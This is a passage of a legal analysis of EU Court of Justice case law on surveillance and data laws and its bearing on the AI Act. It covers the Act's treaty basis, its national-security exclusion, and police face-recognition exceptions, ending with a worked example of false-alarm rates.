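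The Court's reasons apply to more systems than its prohibition covers. A neural network that has stopped learning can be just as hard to explain as one that is still changing. A claimant would argue that if opacity deprives people of a remedy, fixed systems have the same problem, and much of the AI that police forces might want to use would be open to challenge. The police would reply that the judges chose to limit the ban to systems that change without human review, and accepted other software subject to human checks.

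The passage also does not carry over easily to the AI Act, because its prohibition of self-learning systems depends on the word "pre-determined", which the judges took from the PNR Directive. If an EU law expressly allowed such systems for policing, the judges could not rely on that word and would have to decide whether Article 47 alone forbids them. Live face recognition compares faces with a list, so it more closely resembles the screening against databases. The more useful precedent against it would be the limit on that screening to people whom the authorities are seeking or have under alert.

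### Fingerprints: the wrong treaty article

A 2019 regulation required member states to store two fingerprints on the chip of every new identity card. A German citizen refused to give his, and the city of Wiesbaden denied him a card (Pingen 2024, *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards*). The local administrative court, which had also referred the farm subsidy case, doubted the regulation's validity. It pointed out that the rule could affect up to 370 million people, whereas member states had detected only 38,870 forged cards between 2013 and 2017, with the number falling each year.

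In *RL v Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), the Court accepted that fingerprints are especially sensitive and that the measure affected most of the population, but found it proportionate. It reasoned that a fingerprint does not by itself reveal how someone lives, and that the regulation was clear, allowed only qualified and authorised staff to take the prints, and had special rules for children under 12. It held that preventing forgery and identity theft, and making checks work across borders, justified the intrusion.

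They declared the regulation invalid anyway. Lawmakers had based it on Article 21(2) TFEU, which concerns free movement and lets the Parliament and the Council legislate together by the ordinary procedure. The Court held that they should have used Article 77(3), which covers identity cards and requires all governments in the Council to agree, with the Parliament only consulted. A narrow reading could not save the regulation, because interpretation cannot change the procedure by which lawmakers passed it.

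The ruling did not help the claimant. The Court kept the regulation's effects in place until a new one entered into force, by 31 December 2026 at the latest, and the Council adopted a replacement in 2025. According to heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court*, the Wiesbaden court dismissed the claim in December 2024 because it was bound by the Court's findings on fundamental rights. A challenge to a law's legal basis can therefore invalidate the whole law even when the Charter complaint fails, but it does little for a person who objects to the law's content.

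### Company owners: an oversight tool falls

EU anti-money-laundering rules require each member state to keep a register of the people who ultimately own or control companies, so that criminals cannot hide behind shell companies. Originally, authorities, banks and anyone else who showed a legitimate interest could consult the registers. In 2018 lawmakers dropped the legitimate-interest requirement and opened the registers to the general public.

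Luxembourg set up its register under a 2019 law. A businessman, WM, wanted his details kept from the public because he often travelled to unstable countries for work and feared being kidnapped. Sovim, a company, also objected to publication. The Luxembourg District Court asked the Court of Justice about the 2018 amendment, and in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) the Court declared it invalid.

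The judges accepted that fighting money laundering is an important aim and that public access could help, but they found the intrusion neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Anybody could look up an owner for reasons that had nothing to do with money laundering, then keep the information and pass it on. The law firm Elvinger Hoss notes that the Court found this a considerably more serious intrusion than the earlier system. The Commission had said that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges replied that this did not justify opening the registers to everyone.

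Under the amendment, governments could require people to register online before searching and could exempt owners in exceptional circumstances. According to the law firm Luther (2023), the judges held that these optional safeguards neither struck a proper balance nor protected owners sufficiently against abuse.

Anti-corruption campaigners regarded the judgment as a serious setback. Transparency International EU's *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency* said the amendment had made the EU's rules the most progressive of their time. The organisation took comfort from the Court's recognition that journalists and civil society groups have a legitimate interest in the information. The registers survived, and the authorities and banks kept their access. Lawmakers later wrote new rules on who else may see the information.

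### Why the registers fell and the passenger directive survived

The judges could in theory have read "any member of the general public" as "any member of the public with a good reason". That would have reversed the amendment, which lawmakers had passed to remove that condition. But the five-year storage rule for passenger records was just as clear, and the Court read it narrowly without much hesitation. So the wording does not fully explain the different outcomes.

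A better explanation is who received the information. Passenger records go to officials with a defined task, and judges can attach conditions to what officials do, such as prior approval, written criteria or deletion dates. They cannot supervise an anonymous public this way, because once anyone can download a name, no condition on its later use will be effective. The fingerprint regulation was also safer in this respect, since it limited who could take and use the prints.

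The consequences of striking down each law may also have influenced the judges, although they did not say so. The older system of legitimate interest could continue without the 2018 amendment, whereas striking down the PNR Directive would have left the EU with no common rules for passenger screening. The register rules were also easier to strike down because the unlawful part could be separated from the rest, unlike the provisions Poland challenged.

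Inspectors who examine an AI company's training data are officials with a defined task, and the AI Act binds them to confidentiality. On this reasoning, a court that found their powers too broad would be more likely to add conditions to those powers than to strike them down. A rule requiring AI companies to publish training data containing people's names or photographs would be much more likely to be struck down, even if it were meant to let journalists and researchers check on the companies.

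## 2021 to 2024: the AI Act's legal basis and its security exclusions

The judges declared the fingerprint regulation invalid because lawmakers had relied on the wrong treaty article, although they accepted its content. The AI Act relies on two treaty articles, and scholars have raised doubts about the more important one. They have also criticised the Act's exclusions, above all the one for AI that governments use for national security.

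### Two treaty articles

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and every law names the treaty article it relies on, known as its legal basis. Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works, for example by letting a company sell the same product in every member state. Article 16 allows it to make rules on protecting personal data.

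According to recital 3 of the AI Act, Article 16 TFEU is the legal basis for the Act's restrictions on three police uses of AI: identifying people remotely by their biometric data, assessing the risk that a person will offend, and sorting people into categories by their biometric data. Article 114 TFEU is the legal basis for the rest of the Act, including the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

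This division matters in Ireland because a protocol to the treaties exempts it from some EU rules on police data. Recital 40 lists the provisions of the Act that do not bind Ireland where that exemption applies, including the whole ban on live face recognition by police. Denmark has a similar exemption. People scanned by police in Dublin or Copenhagen may therefore be unable to rely on the ban.

### Why lawmakers did not use the police article

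In 2022 a Council working group asked the Council's lawyers for a written opinion on whether the rules on police AI should rest on Article 87(2) TFEU, which covers police cooperation. The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) advised against it.

The lawyers started from the Court's test, under which the right treaty article depends on a law's aim and content, which judges can check, and not on what lawmakers believed they were doing. A law with one main purpose must have a single legal basis. It can have two only if it pursues two inseparable aims and the two articles prescribe compatible procedures. Lawmakers cannot use Article 114 where the treaties contain a more specific article.

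On that test, the lawyers thought the draft looked like a product safety law. It required developers of police software, like developers of hiring software, to test and document their products, and it left national law to decide whether the police could use them. Public security was not among its stated aims. The lawyers also cited a 2019 judgment on the EU's gun rules. Lawmakers had tightened those rules in response to terrorism, but the Court still accepted the internal market as the legal basis because common safety rules help goods to circulate.

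Live face recognition was different because the draft restricted the police directly. The Council's lawyers considered the data protection aim of those rules "inextricably linked" to the market aim, so they thought the law needed both articles, according to Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"*.

Their reasoning fits the draft better than the final Act, which regulates the police more closely. For instance, Article 26(10) requires police to obtain authorisation when they search recorded footage for a suspect. But lawmakers based that rule on Article 16 too, which seems safe because the EU's 2016 directive on police use of personal data has the same legal basis.

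### Doubts about the internal market

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, showed that much of the Commission's draft came from product law. Much of its wording repeated a 2008 decision on marketing products, and its main enforcers, the "market surveillance authorities", already existed to check goods. They worried that the Act could stop national parliaments from adding their own protections, as laws that fully harmonise a field do.

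The final Act gives them some reason to worry. Recital 1 bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that this loss of national power is probably the Act's primary effect. Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes the change more neutrally, as a move from a common market to a "common regulated market" with fundamental rights built into its rules.

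These objections concern how the EU uses Article 114 and do not show that the Act goes beyond it. The Court set the limit in 2000, when it annulled a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade. Lawmakers must point to obstacles to trade that exist or are likely to arise. The AI Act's evidence is rather thin, as recital 3 mentions only that certain member states had "explored" national rules on AI. However, the Court allows lawmakers to act before the obstacles appear, and software crosses borders more easily than almost any other product, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail.

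The Data Retention Directive is the closest precedent. Ireland argued that the directive was really about crime, but in 2009 the Court upheld its internal market basis because it regulated only what phone companies had to store and left police access to national law. The lack of rules on police access counted against the directive in 2014, but adding them would have weakened its claim to be an internal market law. The drafters of the AI Act avoided this problem by using Article 16 as a second basis, which lets the Act limit what the police do.

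### What a wrong basis would mean

Since a 2002 tobacco case, the Court has treated a wrong legal basis as a formality unless it affected the procedure for adopting the act. The Court found the fingerprint regulation invalid on this ground because the correct article required every government to agree. Articles 114, 16(2) and 87(2) all use the ordinary procedure, so choosing the wrong one for the AI Act would not have changed the procedure as drastically.

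The choice of legal basis could still matter because Ireland and Denmark take part in police cooperation laws on special terms. In 2014 the Court annulled a directive on exchanging drivers' details after traffic offences because it should have been based on the transport article rather than Article 87(2), on police cooperation. Both articles used the ordinary legislative procedure, but the police article had left Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom outside the directive. The Court kept the directive's effects in place for up to a year while lawmakers replaced it. If judges ever found that some of the AI Act's police rules had the wrong basis, they would probably also keep those rules in effect until lawmakers could replace them.

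A finding that Article 114 could not support the Act at all would be far more serious. The rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models would fall, and the obvious alternative legal basis, Article 352 TFEU, requires unanimity in the Council. Only companies would have much reason to seek this, since a person with a privacy complaint would lose the Act's protection if they won. A developer could raise the point in a plea of illegality when challenging a fine.

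### The AI Omnibus and sensitive data

The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 cites Article 114 as its only legal basis. Article 114 suits most of the regulation's content, such as later deadlines and simpler paperwork. It is less suited to Article 4a, which allows organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI.

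The 2024 Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, nobody else may have access to the data, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the extension was a central concern in the January 2026 opinion of Europe's data protection authorities on the proposal.

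A challenger could argue that a permission to process personal data belongs under Article 16, the more specific article. The defence would be that the data rule is incidental to the market rules, because correcting bias is part of making a sound product. The 2024 Act treated the narrower permission as incidental too. Even if the challenger were right, the Parliament and the Council would have followed the same procedure. The main difference is again in Ireland and Denmark, since Article 4a also covers police data and a police force could presumably use it. The argument would do little for the people whose data are involved.

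### How the national security exclusion got its wording

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*), so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is also exempt. The Act's bans, including the one on live face recognition, do not apply to these systems either.

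The Court of Justice drew a different line in *La Quadrature du Net*, based on whether a private company or the state itself processes the data.

The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not mention national security in this provision. According to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, it excluded only systems that people develop or use exclusively for military purposes. The wider exclusion came from the governments:

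- Early in 2021 they had proposed almost the same words for the failed ePrivacy Regulation.
- Later in 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council, added national security to a compromise text of the AI Act.
- The Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022 already contained the phrase about the type of entity.
- The Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, without a national security exclusion.
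- The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final wording settled in the last stage of the talks kept the governments' phrase and added the word "exclusively".

The Parliament got a narrower purpose, and the governments got a clause under which it does not matter who does the work.

Lawmakers justified the exclusion in recital 24 mainly by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. They also cited the operational needs of security work and, for the military, international law. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), by its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan, argues that Article 4(2) does not require complete exclusion from EU law. The Court's rulings support that argument. Governments could have accepted some AI rules for security work while keeping responsibility for it, but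 chose not to.

### Does it contradict the case law?

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) argues that lawmakers went against the Court's rulings by ignoring the distinction between public and private bodies. On this view, those rulings form part of the EU's primary law and outrank the AI Act, so a future judgment could bring the Act's scope into conformity with them. Vogiatzoglou had earlier criticised the same distinction, though, for leaving too much surveillance outside EU law.

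However, the Court drew this line when interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, and lawmakers can give a different law a different scope. The Court's only holding on the treaty itself was that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. The AI Act's exclusion doesn't depend on purpose alone, because lawmakers wrote it into the Act. Vogiatzoglou's argument is therefore strong against the claim that Article 4(2) forced the exclusion on the EU, but much weaker as proof that the exclusion is invalid.

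A simpler reply, which Vogiatzoglou largely accepts, is that the exclusion stops only the AI Act from applying. Article 2(7) keeps EU data protection law in place. That law has its own national security exception, but the Court's distinction between public and private actors still determines when the exception applies. If an AI system uses data that a phone company or a shop collected and has to hand over, data protection law applies, and the Charter applies with it.

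That safety net does not cover systems that use no personal data, nor does it cover data that an intelligence service collects and analyses entirely by itself. It also cannot replace the duties specific to the AI Act, such as testing a system for accuracy before sale.

### One tool, two customers

Suppose a company sells crowd-analysis software to a country's intelligence service and to its police. France allowed something similar at the 2024 Paris Olympics, where AI cameras looked for "abnormal behaviour" in crowds (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026, *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*). If the software only counts people and measures crowd density, it is probably not high-risk, so most of the Act's duties would not apply, whoever bought it. If it also infers from people's faces and gait whether they are angry or about to attack, the Act treats that as emotion recognition,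 which is high-risk.

| What happens | AI Act | EU data protection law and the Charter |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor offers one version to both customers | Applies to the vendor | Apply if the vendor handles personal data |
| The police use it at a demonstration | Applies | Apply |
| The intelligence service uses it on its own cameras | Does not apply | Do not apply; national law and the European Convention on Human Rights do |
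| The service orders a shopping centre to supply footage for it | Does not apply to the service | Apply to the shopping centre |
| The vendor runs the software for the service under contract | Does not apply | Probably apply to the vendor |
| The service lends its copy to the police, who look for pickpockets | Applies to the police, who must make sure that the software complies | Apply |
| The vendor builds a separate version for the service alone | Does not apply to that version | Depends on who processes the data |

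The conflict is clearest in the contract case. The vendor's staff analyse the same faces on the same screens, but the AI Act does not cover their work, while data protection law probably does. The latter is uncertain because the Court's rulings concerned phone companies under legal orders, and a contractor that merely carries out the service's instructions might count as part of the state.

Recital 24 suggests that a vendor with both national security and other customers can sell one compliant system to all of them, and that an intelligence service may then use it for security work without falling under the Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks the vendor will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, but most vendors would find a single system cheaper. Vogiatzoglou does expect few companies to build systems purely for national security, and concludes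 that the exclusion may be more of a "power play" than a rule with much practical effect.

That may be true for vendors, but the exclusion also frees the intelligence service from its own duties as a user. Unlike the police, it need not arrange human oversight of a high-risk system or assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A well-tested emotion detector can still do a lot of harm if nobody checks how its operators use the alerts.

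### Struck down, narrowed or never tested

The Court is unlikely to strike the exclusion down. It does not authorise surveillance, so a claimant would struggle to show that the EU interferes with a right. Kokott's reasoning in the insurance case also favours the exclusion, since Article 4(2) gives lawmakers a good reason to leave national security out. Without the exclusion, the Act would cover intelligence services, and governments would have a serious argument that this breached the treaties.

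The Court is more likely to read the exclusion narrowly. A national judge hearing a complaint about police surveillance of a protest could ask it what "national security" means in Article 2(3), without questioning the provision's validity. The Court would probably use its 2020 definition, which does not cover even serious crime, because Recital 24 relies on the treaty article the Court was interpreting in that ruling. Vogiatzoglou, citing a ruling against Poland, points out that the Court also interprets security exceptions strictly. The word "exclusively" leaves little room for mixed purposes.

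However, the definition works badly when a company puts software on the market, because nobody can know what threats customers will face over the years they use it. The Court also could not easily disregard the phrase about the type of entity. It did something similar with the storage rule for passenger records, but only to save a law from invalidity. It would have less reason to rewrite the AI Act while data protection law still covers private companies.

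National courts can check security claims. In 2017, Spain introduced software called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. The civil society organisation Civio asked for its source code, and the government refused on grounds of national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. The case did not involve the AI Act, but it shows how broadly officials may interpret national security. Prabu and Wisniak, who both work for ECNL, also describe a 2024 French law that allows an experimental algorithm to look for signs of foreign interference. The French parliament's intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". A threat described that way is hard to distinguish from the permanent risks that the EU Court of Justice has refused to treat as national security.

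Many uses may never reach a court, because intelligence services do not tell people when software has flagged them and governments often classify the programmes. Prabu and Wisniak therefore advise campaigners to work with investigative journalists as well as bring strategic lawsuits. Until a case arrives, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the security exclusions, which governments' own lawyers will have interpreted first.

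The exclusion still leaves national parliaments free to regulate AI in security work more strictly, because the Act does not harmonise that area. Danes je nov dan has asked Slovenia to do so through a protocol that defines when AI use counts as national security and a public register of the AI systems the state uses.

### Foreign police, border databases and the closed register

Three smaller carve-outs concern policing and migration. The AI Omnibus left all of them unchanged.

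Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that they offer "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. In the transfer cases, "adequate" came to mean essentially equivalent to EU protection, and a court could give it the same meaning here. The weak point is that Recital 22 leaves the assessment to the authorities that supervise the police under the Act and does not require a published decision that anyone could challenge. But European police who use the results remain accountable under EU law, so a person harmed by a faulty foreign match can sue them.

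Article 111(1) gives AI components in the EU's large border, visa and asylum databases until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they enter service before 2 August 2027. This treats migrants worse than other people for several years. Unlike the insurers' exception, the delay has an end date, so it would probably survive a court challenge as long as lawmakers do not keep extending it.

Under Article 49(4), high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public part of the EU's database. This is the most vulnerable of the three. People cannot contest a system they don't know exists, so the right to a remedy in Article 47 of the Charter is at stake. The duty to publish general information about automated analysis, from *La Quadrature du Net*, also supports a challenge. The defence is that the closed register does not stop a government from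 publishing such information elsewhere, or a judge from examining the system.

In *AI at the Borders*, a student note in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, Ibsais (2025) makes the broadest Charter case against these exemptions, arguing that they breach the rights to privacy, data protection, asylum and non-discrimination. Ibsais describes Greek refugee camps where a system called Centaur uses drones, thermal cameras and behavioural analysis to detect threats, and cites several studies that found little or no link between immigration and crime. Ibsais contends that, on this evidence, security cannot justify watching everyone at the border. The note also relies on *Johnston* (1986), a case about Northern Ireland's police in which the Court held that exceptions for public safety must be proportionate and open to judicial review.

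The note is strongest on indirect discrimination. Software that learns from past border decisions may flag Arab, African and Muslim applicants more often, and European courts do not require proof of intent to find such discrimination. But the note treats the exclusions as permission for surveillance, when they only leave it to other laws. It also reads the national security exclusion as covering border control in general, although recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security uses within the Act. It claims that refugees lack the direct access to the Court of Justice that EU citizens have, but the same narrow rules apply to both.

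The rights group Danes je nov dan points out that the Act does not class some predictive tools as high-risk, such as those that help governments restrict migration, so their users escape most of its duties. A court could hardly add these tools to the high-risk list. But EU law governs border checks and asylum procedures, so the Charter binds the officials who carry them out whether or not the AI Act covers their software. An asylum seeker who can show that a program sorted applicants by origin would do better to challenge the decision in their own case than the tool's omission from the list.

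## 2025 to 2026: the exceptions for biometric identification

Critics' clearest Charter complaint about the AI Act concerns police use of face recognition. The Act bans the police from identifying people live in public places but lets governments allow it for listed purposes. A court would have to consider how wide those exceptions are. It would also have to identify which law lets the police scan people, because the Act leaves each member state to decide whether to allow it.

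### The ban and its three exceptions

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) is narrower than its reputation suggests. The system must identify people without their active involvement, so a passport gate does not count. It must work in "real time", which includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by holding footage for a minute. The place must be open to the public but can be privately owned, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) criticises the ban for leaving out borders and migrant detention centres. The purpose must be law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers on its own behalf to catch thieves is outside the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, though it must still comply with the GDPR. The ban also covers only the *use* of these systems, so companies may still sell them.

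The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text in force since July 2026. It lets governments allow live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
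- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if national law punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The exception for suspects is the widest because it requires no present danger. Annex II lists 16 offences, including murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that none of the 16 has a common European definition. Some countries define rape by the lack of consent and others do not, so the police might lawfully scan a crowd for a suspect in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

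The four-year threshold also excludes less than it seems to, because it refers to the maximum sentence, and many offences with a high maximum usually lead to a much shorter sentence. In the passenger-data case, the Court made the same criticism of a three-year maximum, which it thought could cover ordinary crime.

### What the police must do first

A government that wants to use the exceptions has to go through several steps.

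1. **Pass a law.** Under Article 5(5), national law must specify which purposes and offences qualify, who approves requests and who supervises the police. The government must notify the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. A country without such a law has a complete ban.
2. **Assess the effect on fundamental rights.** The police must describe, among other things, how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it affects and what could go wrong. They must also register the system in the EU database. In urgent cases they may register it afterwards.
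3. **Get approval for each use.** A court or an independent administrative authority must be satisfied, on "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must keep the period, the area and the people covered to what is strictly necessary.
4. **Ask within 24 hours if the case was urgent.** According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, the police may start without approval only if getting it beforehand was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
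5. **Check the matches.** The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that two trained people must confirm each match separately. That rule comes from Article 14(5), which allows national law to drop it for the police.
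6. **Report it.** The police notify each use to the data protection authority and to the authority that enforces the AI Act. Both send the Commission annual reports, from which it publishes aggregated figures.

This covers most of what the Court found missing in the Data Retention Directive, but Article 5 leaves gaps. It requires the police to delete data only after a refusal of authorisation, so it sets no deadline for deleting the faces of passers-by in an approved operation. It hardly regulates who may be on the watchlist, beyond requiring the police to target particular people. It does not require anyone to tell the public that cameras scanned them. Giannini and Tas add that the article does not specify who must weigh the consequences of a scan, or when. They also worry that under the terrorism exception the police may not know whom they are looking for and could target people who are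 not suspects.

### Searching recordings

The police can also use face recognition on footage they already have. The Act calls this "post" remote biometric identification and treats it as high-risk rather than banning it. Article 26(10) sets the conditions (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| | Live identification | Searching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
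| Crimes | 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
| When | Beforehand, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Beforehand, or a request within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Uses that need no approval | None | The first identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
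| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for the initial identification of a suspect probably covers the most common use. If a camera films a robbery, the police can compare the robber's face with their database without approval. They need approval only to search later for a person they already suspect, for example in the recordings of every camera in the city.

Giannini and Tas describe the approving authorities as the same in both cases, but Article 26(10) leaves out the word "independent". The omission matters because the Court held in *Prokuratuur* that a prosecutor in charge of the investigation could not approve access to revealing phone data. A national law could therefore satisfy Article 26(10) and still break that rule. A single face match reveals much less than months of phone records, but a search through weeks of street footage can show where someone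 lives, worships and meets friends.

Giannini and Tas think that searching recordings may be more intrusive than live scanning, because the police have more footage and more time to analyse it. A demonstrator may fear being identified months after the event, and the rules on live scanning don't address that fear.

Until December 2027, the police data directive of 2016 is the main EU restraint on biometric searches of recordings by police. Its Article 10 allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and authorisation by law. In 2023 the Court held in a Bulgarian case that, under that article, the police may not systematically take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 39* page, the directive will still apply to searches of recordings after the new rules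 start. Under *Recital 41*, Denmark's exemption from EU police data rules also covers Article 26(10) of the AI Act.

### Exceptions to the other bans

Three more bans in Article 5 have exceptions that matter to the police:

- **Emotion recognition.** The Act bans it only in workplaces and schools, and allows it even there for medical or safety reasons. The police may use it on a suspect or a crowd as a high-risk system.
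- **Biometric categorisation.** Nobody may sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". EDRi notes that gender, health and disability are not on the list at all.
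- **Predictive policing.** The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Software that helps officers assess someone's involvement in a crime is legal if the assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to that crime.

The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police force can add one more piece of information to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. A person flagged by such software could still cite the passenger-data ruling, in which the Court objected to self-learning systems partly because nobody may be able to find out why they flagged someone.

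Governments asked for many of these exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation of more than 100 documents, including some from meetings of the governments' ambassadors in Brussels. The investigation found that France led the campaign for exceptions, with support from Italy, Hungary, Sweden and others. This explains the exceptions but would hardly help a claimant, because the Court judges a law by its content, not the motives of the governments that negotiated it.

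### A restriction is not a permission

If someone scanned by a police camera wants to challenge the law that allowed it, the relevant law is usually national law rather than the AI Act. A member state "may decide" to permit live identification, and if it does nothing, the ban applies in full. Under recital 38, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act is "not intended to provide the legal basis" for police processing of personal data, so that basis comes from national law. The Charter applies to that law because a government that uses the exceptions is acting under the conditions of the Act and the police data directive. A national judge can therefore set the national law aside without the Court of Justice declaring anything invalid.

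One of critics' two arguments against the Act itself comes from *Test-Achats*, in which the Court struck down an exception that could indefinitely defeat the aim of its own law. The ban on live identification exists largely because people who feel watched may stay away from demonstrations and other public life. A passer-by cannot tell whether a camera is being used to find a murderer or to find her, so a camera used under an exception affects her in much the same way as one used without any law. Giannini and Tas quote a study for the European Parliament that described the result as a framework for the "widespread use" of these systems.

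The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the insurance opt-out let a whole industry in a member state carry on as before. The AI Act's exceptions require separate approval for each operation, and much stays illegal, including live scanning for minor offences, so they look more like the limited derogations that the Court said it would accept. The Charter also guarantees equal treatment of men and women but contains no right to a ban on face recognition, so the judges would have to weigh privacy against public security in the usual way.

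The Act's distinction between live scans and recordings is less coherent. Police can search footage of a crowd afterwards for any offence, often without approval, and this gives people as much reason to stay away from a demonstration as a live scan does. Judges could not easily fix this, because they can remove an exception from a ban but would have to write new law to extend the ban to recordings.

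The other argument relies on the 2014 ruling on phone records, which requires an EU act that orders a serious intrusion to contain the main safeguards itself. The AI Act does not order anyone to scan faces, so the rule seems not to apply. But Giannini and Tas point out that, for live identification, Recital 38 makes Article 5 a special rule that replaces Article 10 of the police data directive. By late 2024, many countries, such as Italy and the Netherlands, had simply copied Article 10 into national law, which Europe's data protection regulators consider too vague to justify biometric processing. If the police could rely directly on the AI Act instead, they would avoid that obstacle. The Act would then be the source of the intrusion, and its lack of rules on deleting passers-by's data would count heavily against it.

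Giannini and Tas themselves conclude that the police need a national law before they can use the exceptions, which seems right given Article 5(5). The argument is therefore much stronger against a police force that claims to act on the AI Act alone than against the Act itself.

The Act would probably also survive if a government copied Article 5 word for word and a judge found the result inadequate. The Act requires states to write "the necessary detailed rules", so the Court could condemn the copy for lacking them. States may make their rules stricter, but not more lenient, said Irina Orssich of the AI Office, quoted by Biometric Update. The passenger directive, by contrast, obliged every government to screen travellers.

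The Act itself would be at serious risk only if the Court decided that no safeguards could justify scanning everyone in a public place for one of the listed purposes. Advocate General Kokott's objection in the insurance case, that the EU may not authorise breaches of fundamental rights even as an option, would then apply to Article 5(5). The exception for suspects is the most at risk. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court allowed automated analysis of everyone's phone data only against a serious threat to national security, and a search for a drug trafficker falls far short of that threshold. Governments would answer, and the Court might accept, that a scan lasts a few hours in a few streets and that, as in *Hadopi*, careful handling of the data makes the intrusion less serious.

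### 100,000 faces and five suspects

Accuracy bears on several parts of the proportionality test. Even a system with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Suppose that cameras at a station scan 100,000 people in a day, five of whom are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of the people on the list and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 100 people by mistake and four or five correctly.

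Suppose a biometric identification system scans 100,000 people, five of them suspects, and that it recognises 90% of suspects and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will find four or five of the suspects (0.9 × 5 = 4.5) and raise about 100 false alarms (0.1% of 99,995). Only about 4% of the alerts will be correct, because innocent people so heavily outnumber suspects. That share falls if fewer suspects pass, and on a day when none do, every alert is wrong.

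The false-alarm rate makes a very large difference. In the table, only that rate changes, while the 100,000 people, the five suspects and the 90% detection rate stay the same.

| False-alarm rate | Comparable result | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Roughly what Germany's federal police reported in 2018 from a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station | 100 | 4% |
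| 0.017% | London police software with 10,000 people on the watchlist, tested by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023 | 17 | 21% |
| 0.002% | The same software with 1,000 people on the watchlist | 2 | About 70% |
| 0.0003% | London police operations in the year to September 2025 | Fewer than 1 | 94% |

The last row comes from street use rather than laboratory tests. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts in that year out of more than three million faces. EDRi cites the force's early pilots, in which only about 19% of alerts were right. The first figure is a share of faces and the second a share of alerts, but accuracy has improved, and critics who rely on the old pilots are now easy to answer. Britain is no longer in the EU, but an EU police force could buy similar software.

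These rates depend on the system's settings and the length of the watchlist. Requiring a closer match before the system raises an alert produces fewer false alarms but misses more suspects. A longer watchlist gives every passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it, which is why the laboratory found about eight times as many false alarms with a list ten times as long. Governments that keep their watchlists short, as the Act's wording about a specifically targeted person suggests they should, will have fewer false alarms to justify.

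In court, the numbers would enter at several points:

- **Suitability.** The measure only has to contribute to the aim. The Court accepted passenger screening although at least five out of six matches were wrong. At a rate of 0.1% the camera system does considerably worse, with more than 20 wrong alerts for each right one, but it still finds suspects, so it would probably pass.
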